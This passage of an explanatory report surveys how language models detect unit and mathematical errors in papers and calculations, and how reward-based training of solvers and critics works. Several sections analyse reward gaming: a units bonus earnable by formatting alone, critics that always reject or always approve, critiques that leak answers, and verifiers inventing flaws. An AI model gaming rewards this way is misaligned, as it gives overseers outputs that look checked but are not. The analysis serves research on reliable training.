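| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

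Part of the gap in the last column comes from how many passages each model reported. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, while Gemini returned four.

The rates are also low by design, since the filters removed errors that GPT-5 or Gemini could easily find. GPT-5 had missed all of the remaining GPT-5-written errors during filtering, but it found 30.9% of them in the final test. Although the final test accepted looser matches than the filter did, this result suggests that a model can miss errors in one run that it finds in another.

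A hit shows only that a model pointed to a relevant passage. In the collusion paper, Grok 4 scored a hit by quoting the altered formula as its sixth passage. The judging model rejected the match, but the similarity score of 0.62 was enough for it to count. The test doesn't show whether Grok 4 identified what was wrong with the formula. It also doesn't measure false alarms, because the models never reviewed the unaltered papers.

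### Newer models and clean copies

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent to be in the models' training data. They also included unaltered papers in the test.

The examples from Zubeldia and colleagues include a dimensional error, which they class as blatant, and a singular denominator, which they class as subtle. The first adds a mass to a formula for the logarithm of a galaxy's star formation rate, where the other terms are pure numbers. The second starts a sum of terms divided by n² at n = 0 instead of n = 1, so the first term divides by zero. They don't report separate detection rates for either kind, and there would be too few cases for useful ones. The astrophysics papers contain only 14 blatant mathematics errors, divided among three kinds.

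The next table gives the share of all planted mathematics errors that each of three models found. The short prompt asked only for a referee report, while the detailed one explained what to check and how.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
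| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 45.2% | 11.1% | 62.2% |

Gemini's results resemble those on faulty questions, where models also reported many more faults when asked to look for them. A shorter list of things to check raised GPT-5.5's detection of mathematics errors in astrophysics to 90.5%. But with this list, 17.1% of its objections to clean papers were false, up from 8.7% with the short prompt.

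Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in the clean astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections. These figures are rough because the mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the systems under test, helped determine which objections were false, and no person checked its results.

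Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, combines language models with mechanical checks. Its mathematics module extracts a paper's main equations and tests them with computer algebra and a unit checker. Skepthical found 31 of the mathematics errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 7 of them appeared in the module's section of the reviews. Language models reading the whole paper found most of the others. This fits the limits of mechanical checks, since many wrong formulas have consistent units, and algebra can't refute a formula that the paper states without deriving it.

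In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system, which used GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers from eight fields. It found 83.3% of false claims but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits such as flipped signs and changed indices. Some of these edits may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 planted errors of all types and judged 33 valid. Most of the doubtful ones were changed numbers or empirical claims.

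Missing information can be harder to notice than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Models might also miss omissions in derivations, such as a missing explanation of why a divisor can't be zero, although Litvak didn't test this.

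Models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds. Xi and colleagues also made their set harder by filtering. A model's score on planted errors therefore depends heavily on which errors the designer considers fair. Nguyen and colleagues add that errors written by a language model may be easy for other language models to notice.

### Searching published papers for real errors

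Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for errors that were already in published papers. They sampled 2,500 AI papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as wrong formulas or contradictions between text and tables, and a second call tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It had no separate category for unit errors, but it classed 54.0% of the mistakes as mathematics or formula errors, which range from typos in equations to invalid proofs.

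To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning these could change a result or mislead a reader. All 60 papers came from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, so its precision could differ on the other papers.

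One confirmed mistake is in a proof that claims an upper bound on the ratio of one policy's probability density to another's. The first policy always chooses one exact action, while the second samples uniformly from a continuous range. The ratio doesn't exist because the first policy puts all its probability on a single point, and the second gives any single point a probability of zero. The mistake is close to a division by zero and invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

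Some false alarms came from unusual notation, and others from errors in reading the PDF. In one paper, the text extraction dropped a square root, so the checker flagged a formula that wasn't in the paper. The same error would turn the formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(L/g), into 2πL/g, which has units of seconds squared. A unit checker would be right to reject that version, even though the formula in the original paper was correct.

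Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to measure how many the checker would miss, because nobody has a complete list of the errors already in a paper. The checker found 60.0% of the planted errors, and 66.7% of those in mathematics. GPT-5 had found only 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS*. The checker's second call and the lack of a limit on objections may explain some of this difference, but so may the choice of planted errors.

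If the measured precision held for every paper, the checker would have found an average of about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If the 60% recall also held, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. The second estimate is especially uncertain because it assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones.

### Errors that authors have admitted

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because of a critical error. About four-fifths were in mathematics or physics. Each model could list up to five problems per paper, and its answer was counted as correct only if two judging models agreed that one of those problems was the error the authors had described.

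OpenAI's o3 found the error in 48.2% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11.0%. The judges accepted only 29.5% of o3's objections as real problems, and 35.2% of Gemini's. These estimates depend strongly on the judges. o3 would have been credited with finding the error in 80.4% of the papers if Gemini had been the only judge, and in 50.2% if o3 had been. Gemini once accepted a complaint about an unnumbered equation as a match for an error in equation 13, on the grounds that the two were probably the same equation.

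Newer models seem to do better at this. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The papers came from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which collects errors confirmed by authors or retraction notices. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%). The best earlier result was 21.1%, but it was graded more strictly, so it isn't directly comparable.

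Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the tool raised on these papers. When they offered it to authors at two conferences, about 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues also explain why rerunning a model is a poor solution. Suppose each run lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 issues to read, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none found the error.

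Withdrawn papers are not typical, because someone has already noticed the error and described it clearly. They may also contain other errors that nobody has recorded, as *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* warns, so an objection missing from the answer key isn't necessarily a false alarm.

### When few arguments contain an error

A precision of 83.2% is possible partly because mistakes of some kind are common in papers. A checker that looks only for unit errors would have far fewer errors to find. Suppose 2% of arguments contain a unit error, and a checker has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 arguments, 200 contain an error and the checker flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound arguments. Only 180 of its 670 warnings are correct, a precision of about 27%.

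Better recall would barely improve precision. Even if the checker caught all 200 errors, only 29% of its warnings would be right. If it kept its 90% recall but cut its false-alarm rate to 0.5%, it would raise only 49 false alarms, and 79% of its warnings would be right.

The best current models come closer to this on short calculations. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test on medical physics, five models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) each caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, and half of the calculations contained one, far more than in real clinical work. If only 2% contained an error, about a third of the warnings from a model with 96.7% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate would be correct.

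A small test can't establish that a false-alarm rate is low enough. *MedPhysBench*'s test set has 150 correct calculations. A model that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If 2% of calculations contained errors, about half of that model's warnings would be wrong.

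## Training with rewards and data about units

Most of the tests so far measured models as their developers released them. Researchers have also trained models on units, either by giving them examples to imitate or by rewarding solutions that pass a check. The experiments below used small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and most measured how well the trained model solves problems.

### Learning units from examples

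Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception*, built a database of 1,778 units. Each entry gives a unit's dimension as a list of exponents, much like Allen's vectors, and its conversion factor to a standard unit. They used the database to generate questions for seven tasks and trained LLaMA-7B on them. The table compares the trained model with GPT-4. The first row shows F1 scores, and the others show precision on four-option questions.

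| Task | GPT-4 | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quantities in a text | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| Match a unit to a kind of quantity | 66.7% | 62.8% |
| Pick a unit that can be compared with another | 68.9% | 83.0% |
| Infer the dimension of a missing quantity | 44.4% | 99.1% |
| Work out the dimension of a product or quotient | 31.1% | 66.3% |
| Pick the largest unit | 53.3% | 83.9% |
| Convert between units | 64.5% | 95.5% |

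Unlike GPT-4, the trained model had practised on exactly these kinds of questions, so the table mainly shows that a small model can learn the tasks. Even after training, it got only two-thirds of the products and quotients right. Rejecting the faulty pump calculation requires working out such products and quotients, which an ordinary program does perfectly.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model on Chinese school problems rewritten with more varied units. In one problem, 150 kilograms of pesticide must be diluted from 20% to 5%, which takes 450 kilograms of water. One variant gives the pesticide's weight as 150,000 grams, and another requires the answer in tonnes, which is 0.45. On the harder of two test sets, which has 225 problems, the model solved 50.7%. GPT-4 solved 34.7% alone and 43.6% with WolframAlpha, a calculation engine, but again it had not been trained on such problems.

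A LLaMA model trained on the original problems solved only 18.7%, but its training included neither the seven tasks nor the varied units. A comparison that isolated the seven tasks found that they helped most early in training, and that the model without them also improved with further training. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the varied units. Those variants only replace a unit with another of the same dimension, so they teach unit conversion but include no equations with inconsistent dimensions.

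### Programs that check their own units

Training on unit checks doesn't always improve accuracy. *VerityMath* (2023) paired mathematics word problems with programs that solve them and check their own units. Each program stores units in a Python Counter, which keeps a number for each label, and uses assert statements, which stop the program if a condition is false. For example, a program for the cost of 4 notebooks at $3 each could record the price in dollars per notebook and assert that the total is in dollars.

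The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral on these programs. *VerityMath* reports that this worked slightly worse than an approach without unit checks.

One plausible reason is that the model has to write the checks as well as the solution. *VerityMath* warns that the units and assert statements may be inaccurate, and a wrong assertion can stop a program whose arithmetic is correct. Perrier's checker had a similar problem when it did not allow division by dollars. Longer programs also give a small model more chances to make a mistake.

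### A bonus for recognisable units

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example solutions that include unit checks, but someone has to decide what to reward. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared two rewards for training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that reads text and images, to solve physics problems. The plain reward is 1 if the final answer is right (within 1% for numbers) and 0 otherwise. The other, which Yang calls dense, adds four terms and caps the total at 1.

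| Term | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The final answer is right |
| Format | +0.10 | The final answer is in the required box |
| Units | +0.15 | The solution contains at least one unit, and SymPy recognises every unit found |
| Symbols | +0.20 | The solution contains a fraction whose top and bottom SymPy can read |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The answer breaks a known energy or momentum balance by more than 5% |

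Yang describes the units term as a check of dimensional consistency, but the code only looks up each unit in SymPy, the algebra program, and never compares the two sides of an equation. A solution that inverts the pendulum formula to 2π√(g/L) and reports a period of 19.7 s for a 1 m pendulum would earn the term's 0.15 because metres and seconds are real units.

The symbols term has a similar gap. The code reads the top and bottom of a fraction separately, so it would count 20/0, the amplitude the frictionless formula gives at resonance, as well formed.

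### Eight answers to one problem

These bonuses matter because training compares several answers to the same problem, called a group, and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Yang illustrates this with eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 19.6 newtons, though the actual training used groups of 16.

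| Answer | Plain reward | Plain advantage | Dense reward | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four answers) | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 19.8, with units | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

The dense rewards sum to 5, so their mean is 0.625, and their standard deviation is 0.392. The well-formatted answer 42.0 has an advantage of (0.45 − 0.625)/0.392, or about −0.45. Yang reports an advantage of −0.55 for this answer and a standard deviation of 0.428, but neither follows from the listed rewards.

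Training with the dense reward still discourages the well-formatted 42.0, but less than half as strongly as training with the plain reward. It discourages 19.8 about twice as strongly as that 42.0, even though 19.8 is only 1% off and comes from an arithmetic slip.

The bonuses don't raise the rewards of the four correct answers, because rewards are capped at 1. One of these answers shows its units throughout and another shows almost no working, but both get 1. The units term can therefore do little to encourage correct solutions that show their units. It mostly changes how training ranks wrong answers. Across real training groups, the dense reward reordered 14.3% of pairs of answers, and in 87% of those pairs both answers were wrong.

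The effect could be much stronger in a group with no correct answers. Suppose one of eight wrong answers earns all three bonuses and the other seven earn nothing. The plain reward is 0 for all eight, so they provide no training signal. With the dense reward, the well-formatted answer has an advantage of +2.65, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies a small difference. Yang removed problems that the model always or never solved, which should make such groups less common.

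### Results with and without the bonuses

The next table gives the share of problems solved on four open-ended tests, before training and after training with each reward.

| Test | Before training | Dense reward | Plain reward | Plain minus dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 23.3% | 32.2% | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 40.5% | 45.4% | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 19.2% | 25.6% | +6.4 |
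| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.7% | 37.0% | −0.7 |

The plain reward looks better, but this comparison used only one training run for each reward, with the same random seed. Yang trained two more models with the plain reward, and they scored 43.1% and 43.4% on PhysReason, about 11 points above the first plain run. A second run with the dense reward might have differed from the first by as much. The gaps between the two rewards on OlympiadBench-Physics and PhysOlym-A are more convincing, because the three plain runs scored within about three points of each other on both.

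The largest gap also depended on which model graded the answers. The table uses verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Qwen3-32B was the grader, the dense reward was slightly ahead on the same PhysReason answers (53.5% to 51.9%) and also led on PhysUniBench (56.1% to 52.5%). Yang suggests that the bonuses taught the model to write well-formatted answers that are nearly right, which a lenient grader accepts. That is plausible, but Qwen3-32B also gave the untrained model more than twice the PhysReason score that Claude did, so it was lenient even with answers the bonuses hadn't shaped.

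Yang planned runs with individual terms removed but left them for later work. The result therefore applies only to the bonuses combined, and the units term is not the largest of them. The combined bonuses probably hurt, but the result does not show that rewarding correct dimensions would hurt by itself.

### Making the dimensional check compulsory

*SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used a real dimensional check. It trained Qwen3-8B to find formulas from data. The model receives 200 data points and the name and dimension of every variable, and has to write a formula that fits the data.

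A program works through each formula from its variables upwards, applying the usual rules for dimensions, and checks that the result has the dimension of the target. The reward is

R = P × D × (w₁S + w₂E + w₃N)

P is 1 if the program can read the formula and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the formula passes the dimensional check and 0 otherwise. S measures how closely the formula's structure resembles the true formula's, E is 1 if the two formulas match apart from their numerical constants, and N measures the fit to the data. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of S, E and N.

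D multiplies the other scores, so a formula with the wrong dimensions scores zero, however well it fits the data. Suppose the data come from pendulums of different lengths on different planets, and the true formula for the period is 6.28√(L/g). The inverted formula 6.28√(g/L) scores zero because its dimensions are wrong. The formula 6√(L/g) has the right dimensions, gets full marks for structure and loses only a little for fit. Correct dimensions alone earn nothing, because D only determines whether the other scores count.

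Yao and colleagues measured how often a formula's worst error on the test points stayed within a set tolerance. The untrained model's formulas met this standard on 1.2% of problems. Training it to imitate correct formulas raised the rate to 43.75%, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to 46.48%. These last two percentages match 112 and 119 out of 256, so the gain from reinforcement learning is probably seven formulas, which could be due to chance.

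They also didn't train a model without the dimensional check, so nobody knows whether the check contributed to the gain. In the closest experiment, they removed the physical descriptions, including the dimensions, from the data. Accuracy fell from 43.75% to 42.97%, probably a difference of two formulas, and the average fit improved slightly. The figures with descriptions match those of the model before reinforcement learning, so this experiment appears to test the input data, not the reward.

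A compulsory check can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because if all eight formulas in a group fail, they all score zero and their advantages are zero too. Starting from a model that already imitates correct formulas should make this less common. The check requires the dimension of every variable. Yao and colleagues supply these in the prompt, but for an ordinary report, someone would first have to work them out from the text.

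### Running the solution as a program

A reward can also depend on how a solution behaves when its inputs change. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by a different Yang, develops such a method, RLAWM. It is meant to stop models from silently changing a problem to make it easier.

In their example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail from A to B, then down a quarter-circle of radius R into an electric field. The untrained model wrongly wrote that B is higher than A by R. It then derived v² = −gR, which is impossible because a squared speed can't be negative. It removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of checking the geometry. A unit check would not have caught the error in v² = −gR because both sides have the dimension of speed squared.

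RLAWM makes the model describe the objects, laws and assumptions in a problem before solving it in pseudocode. A small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, and a checker written for that problem runs it. The checkers use 147 templates of physical laws and run about seven tests per solution. Some tests check whether the solution obeys laws such as conservation of energy, and others check whether its intermediate values agree. The checkers can also change an input, rerun the program and check whether the output changes as it should.

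For the ball, one test raises the radius by 10% and checks that a certain speed rises by a factor of √1.1, about 4.9%. The same kind of test would catch the inverted pendulum formula without tracking any units. If a pendulum's length rises by 10%, the correct formula makes its period 4.9% longer, while the inverted one makes it 4.7% shorter. But a missing factor of 2π would pass this test, because it changes the periods before and after the increase in the same proportion. It would also pass a unit check.

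The reward weights the description at 0.4, the tests at 0.4 and the final answer at 0.2. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The scores include partial credit for multi-part problems, so the PhysReason column isn't comparable with the one for Physics-R1.

| Reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| Final answer only | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| Description and final answer | 44.0% | 25.1% |
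| Tests and final answer | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| All three | 47.9% | 29.0% |

Both new terms seem to help, and they help more together. However, every trained model in the table first learned to imitate worked solutions, and only the last three learned from solutions in the new layout. The 12.5-point gain on PhysReason from adding the tests to the answer reward therefore includes the effect of training on different examples.

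Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing their reward with one from a language model that grades each solution against a reference. When both methods started from examples in the new layout, RLAWM scored 47.9% on PhysReason and the grader's reward scored 32.9%. Without those examples, the scores were 37.3% and 31.4%. RLAWM's reward evidently helps in both settings, though much more after the examples. This is better evidence for rewarding physical consistency than Physics-R1 or SymbolicLM provides, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tests from that of the descriptions.

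### How form still earns points

RLAWM also partly rewards form. Some tests only check that the required variables exist and have the right type, and these tests count as much as a test of energy conservation. Of the solutions whose answers were all wrong, 64.1% still earned some reward from the tests. Yang and colleagues present this partial reward as useful feedback on hard problems, and some of it must be, but they don't report how much of it came from tests of physics.

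Solutions can also lose points for their form. The tests gave zero to 19.4% of all solutions, mostly because the program crashed or the checker couldn't match its variable names. One correct solution about a gas cycle counted work done on the gas as positive, while the checker counted work done by the gas as positive. Both conventions are standard, but the mismatch made the solution fail four of nine tests and score only 0.56.

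The tests also accept some wrong answers. One solution calculated the bandwidth of an electrical circuit correctly in its program, then wrote it as R/(2L) instead of R/L in the final answer. The tests didn't check the written formula, so the solution passed all of them. The final-answer term is partly meant to catch such cases.

### When a reward teaches physics

A useful way to judge a reward is to try to raise a wrong solution's score without improving its physics. This is easy with the dense reward of Physics-R1, where adding "1 m" and a readable fraction to a solution that has neither raises its score by 0.35. In SymbolicLM, changing the presentation cannot make up for wrong dimensions, and a formula that passes the dimensional check still has to resemble the true one or fit the data. RLAWM falls in between, because renaming a variable can raise a score but conserving energy usually requires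 better physics.

Giving a model a separate bonus for passing a dimensional check would be risky even if the check were correct. Suppose a problem asks for the tension in a rope connecting two masses, m₁ and m₂. The expressions m₁g, m₂g, (m₁ + m₂)g and m₁m₂g/(m₁ + m₂) all have units of force, so a model could earn the bonus by combining the given quantities until the units fit. Models can take such shortcuts even without the bonus. Yang examined 30 problems that the untrained model got wrong and the model trained with the plain reward got right. One of three recurring faults in the untrained model's answers was a shortcut that had consistent dimensions but gave the wrong answer.

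A dimensional check is therefore most likely to teach physics when it compares the actual terms of an equation and is rewarded only if the solution also does well on other tests. SymbolicLM meets both conditions but includes no run without the check, so it doesn't measure how much the check teaches. A reward for recognisable units mostly teaches formatting, since a model can earn it without relating one quantity to another.

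### Solving problems is not finding errors

All of these methods train a model to produce its own solution or formula. None of the studies measured whether the trained model became better at finding errors in someone else's calculation. Huang and colleagues come closest, with one illustrated question that mixes a unit of force with a unit of force per length. They present their method as able to find this mismatch, which ChatGPT missed in 2023, but a single example is little evidence of how often it would.

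Getting better at solving problems may not make a model better at finding errors, since Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. These rewards also don't penalise false alarms about another person's argument.

This kind of training could even make a model less willing to reject a flawed problem, because the rewards are designed as if every problem had an answer. In Physics-R1's group of eight replies, the one with no final answer had the lowest advantage under the dense reward, −1.59. Ranking that reply last makes sense if the problem is sound, but not if it has no answer.

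RLAWM might work against that habit, since it rewards the model for keeping to the facts in the problem. A model that learned this might be more likely to report a gauge reading that contradicts the rest of the data. But Yang and colleagues score each description against a reference for a solvable problem, and a contradictory problem has no consistent situation to describe. They didn't test the model on contradictory problems.

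## Training models to criticise and to reject

Training a model to criticise is harder than training it to solve problems with known answers, because someone first has to decide what counts as a good objection. Early projects relied on people to write or rank critiques, while later ones mostly use rewards that a program or another model can compute.

### Imitating written critiques

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early attempt to train models to criticise by imitating human critiques of short summaries. Evaluators who saw eight model-written critiques with each summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than evaluators who saw none. On summaries that people had written to be subtly misleading, the share of evaluators who spotted the intended flaw rose from 27% to 45% with the critiques.

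The accompanying paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), reports that the largest increase was in minor flaws, although evaluators also found more serious ones. The critic had learned from the same pool of people it was helping, so it may mostly have reminded them to look for flaws they already knew how to find. OpenAI also found that its models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at explaining why, and that this gap was no smaller in larger models.

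### Planting bugs

For CriticGPT, a critic of computer code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, replaced imitation with human rankings. They started from a GPT-4 model and used this procedure:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into Python code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
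3. The contractor ranks three model-written critiques and their own description, noting which ones catch the bug and which complain about trivia or invented problems.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

In one example, a function should return n separate lists but instead returns n references to a single list, so changing one changes them all.

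A planted bug gives the contractor something specific to look for in each critique. When the code had no planted bug, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code also did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

Critiques with more complaints caught more bugs, but they also contained more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it criticises, and picks the critique with the highest total. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. The first wins by 1.2 to 0.9 if the bonus is 0.1 per passage, but the second wins by 1.9 to 1.6 if the bonus is 0.3.

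CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported nonexistent problems more often. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people can no longer thoroughly check all the code that models write. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews are positive. These reactions provide some evidence about false complaints but very little about missed bugs, because developers can't react to a bug nobody noticed.

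### Rewarding the verdict

If a problem has a known answer, a program can score a critic without human rankings. The critic reads a solution and calls it right or wrong, and it earns a point if that verdict is correct according to the answer key.

A critic can game this reward by always giving the more common verdict. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a critic trained on more wrong solutions than right ones tended to mark everything as wrong, so they balanced the two kinds before training.

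A critic trained on a balanced set can still give the right verdict for a bad reason. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, after discarding those with wrong verdicts. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, this raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the solver used the critiques to revise its answers, the solver's accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues found the critiques were often superficial or too vague to act on.

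The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because a critic that rejected every solution would have scored about 86% if the solutions in the test were typical of that solver.

### Rewarding the fix

Another option is to reward a critique when it helps a solver reach the right answer. The solver writes a solution, reads the critique and tries again. *Critique-RL* tested several versions of this reward on a critic built from Qwen2.5-3B.

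One version of the reward is +1 if the solver corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. This made the critic too conservative, so the solver rarely changed its answers. Another version gives 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the final answer is wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, and the solver changed more right answers to wrong ones.

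A calculation shows why the second version encourages bad objections. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the critic approves it, the solver keeps it. If the critic objects, the solver fixes a wrong answer 20% of the time and makes a right one wrong 50% of the time.

| | Critic approves | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final answer is right | 60% | 38% |
| Average reward for the change in correctness | 0 | −0.22 |
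| Average reward that favours fixes | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The reward that favours fixes is higher for the objection, even though objecting lowers the solver's accuracy by 22 percentage points. Rewarding the change in correctness avoids that mistake, but a critic can always get a safe score of 0 by approving everything.

A critic could also earn the full reward for a fix without identifying the error, by solving the problem itself and giving the solver the answer. Tang and colleagues removed from their imitation data critiques that risked leaking the answer, but their reward formula has no penalty for leaks.

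### Combining the two rewards

*Critique-RL* first trains the critic on verdicts alone. It then rewards the solver's final answer, adds a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage behaviour. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as both solver and critic. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards only the fix.

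| Critic's training | Correct verdicts | Solver's accuracy after the critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| CTRL | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| *Critique-RL* | 85.2% | 58.4% |

The gain was much smaller on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, where the critic raised the solver's accuracy from 63.4% to 65.7%. With the 3B model on MATH, removing the measures that protect verdicts from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 77.7% and the solver's accuracy from 48.6% to 47.3%.

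RefCritic gives the critic one point for a correct verdict. If the critic correctly rejects a solution, it also receives a reward for fixes, equal to the share of the solver's eight new attempts that are right. On the 2025 AIME, training on verdicts alone raised the solver's accuracy after critique to 18.5%. Further training raised it to 19.6% with the same reward and to 21.2% with the reward for fixes added. Most of the gain came from rewarding verdicts. With a stronger solver and critic, adding the reward for fixes raised accuracy by about one percentage point on this test and slightly lowered it on two others.

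This formula also encourages the critic to reject solutions, because a correct rejection can earn up to two points and a correct approval earns only one. If half of the new attempts succeed, the critic earns more on average by rejecting any solution that is less than 60% likely to be right.

The stronger critic's score on *ProcessBench* rose from 68.8 to 77.1 after training, even though the training data didn't label which steps were wrong. But Tang and colleagues filtered out unsolvable problems, so their results don't show whether the critic would detect a faulty question.

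A solver also needs to withstand a mistaken critic. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the solver by judging its answer before and after criticism, with separate reward weights for correcting a wrong answer, keeping a right one, giving up a right one and staying wrong. Such training could help a solver keep a correct calculation when a critic wrongly reports an error.

### Checking the critic's reasons

Proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors). They trained a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the gap between the predicted score and the expert's.

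Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invents the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw can reduce the reward to zero. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted proof scores. The meta-verifier also assigned these quality scores, so some of the rise could reflect critiques that suit this grader.

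Shao and colleagues then trained the model to write proofs and assess them honestly. The reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The model receives 1 for a complete proof with an accurate assessment. For a worthless proof, it receives 0.24 if it correctly describes the fatal flaw and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. With extensive search, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that the verifier was useful for training a prover, but it doesn't measure how often the verifier rejects sound proofs.

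In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They started from Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, and changed its training one step at a time. The table shows results on 94 university-level proofs held out of training.

| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
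| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
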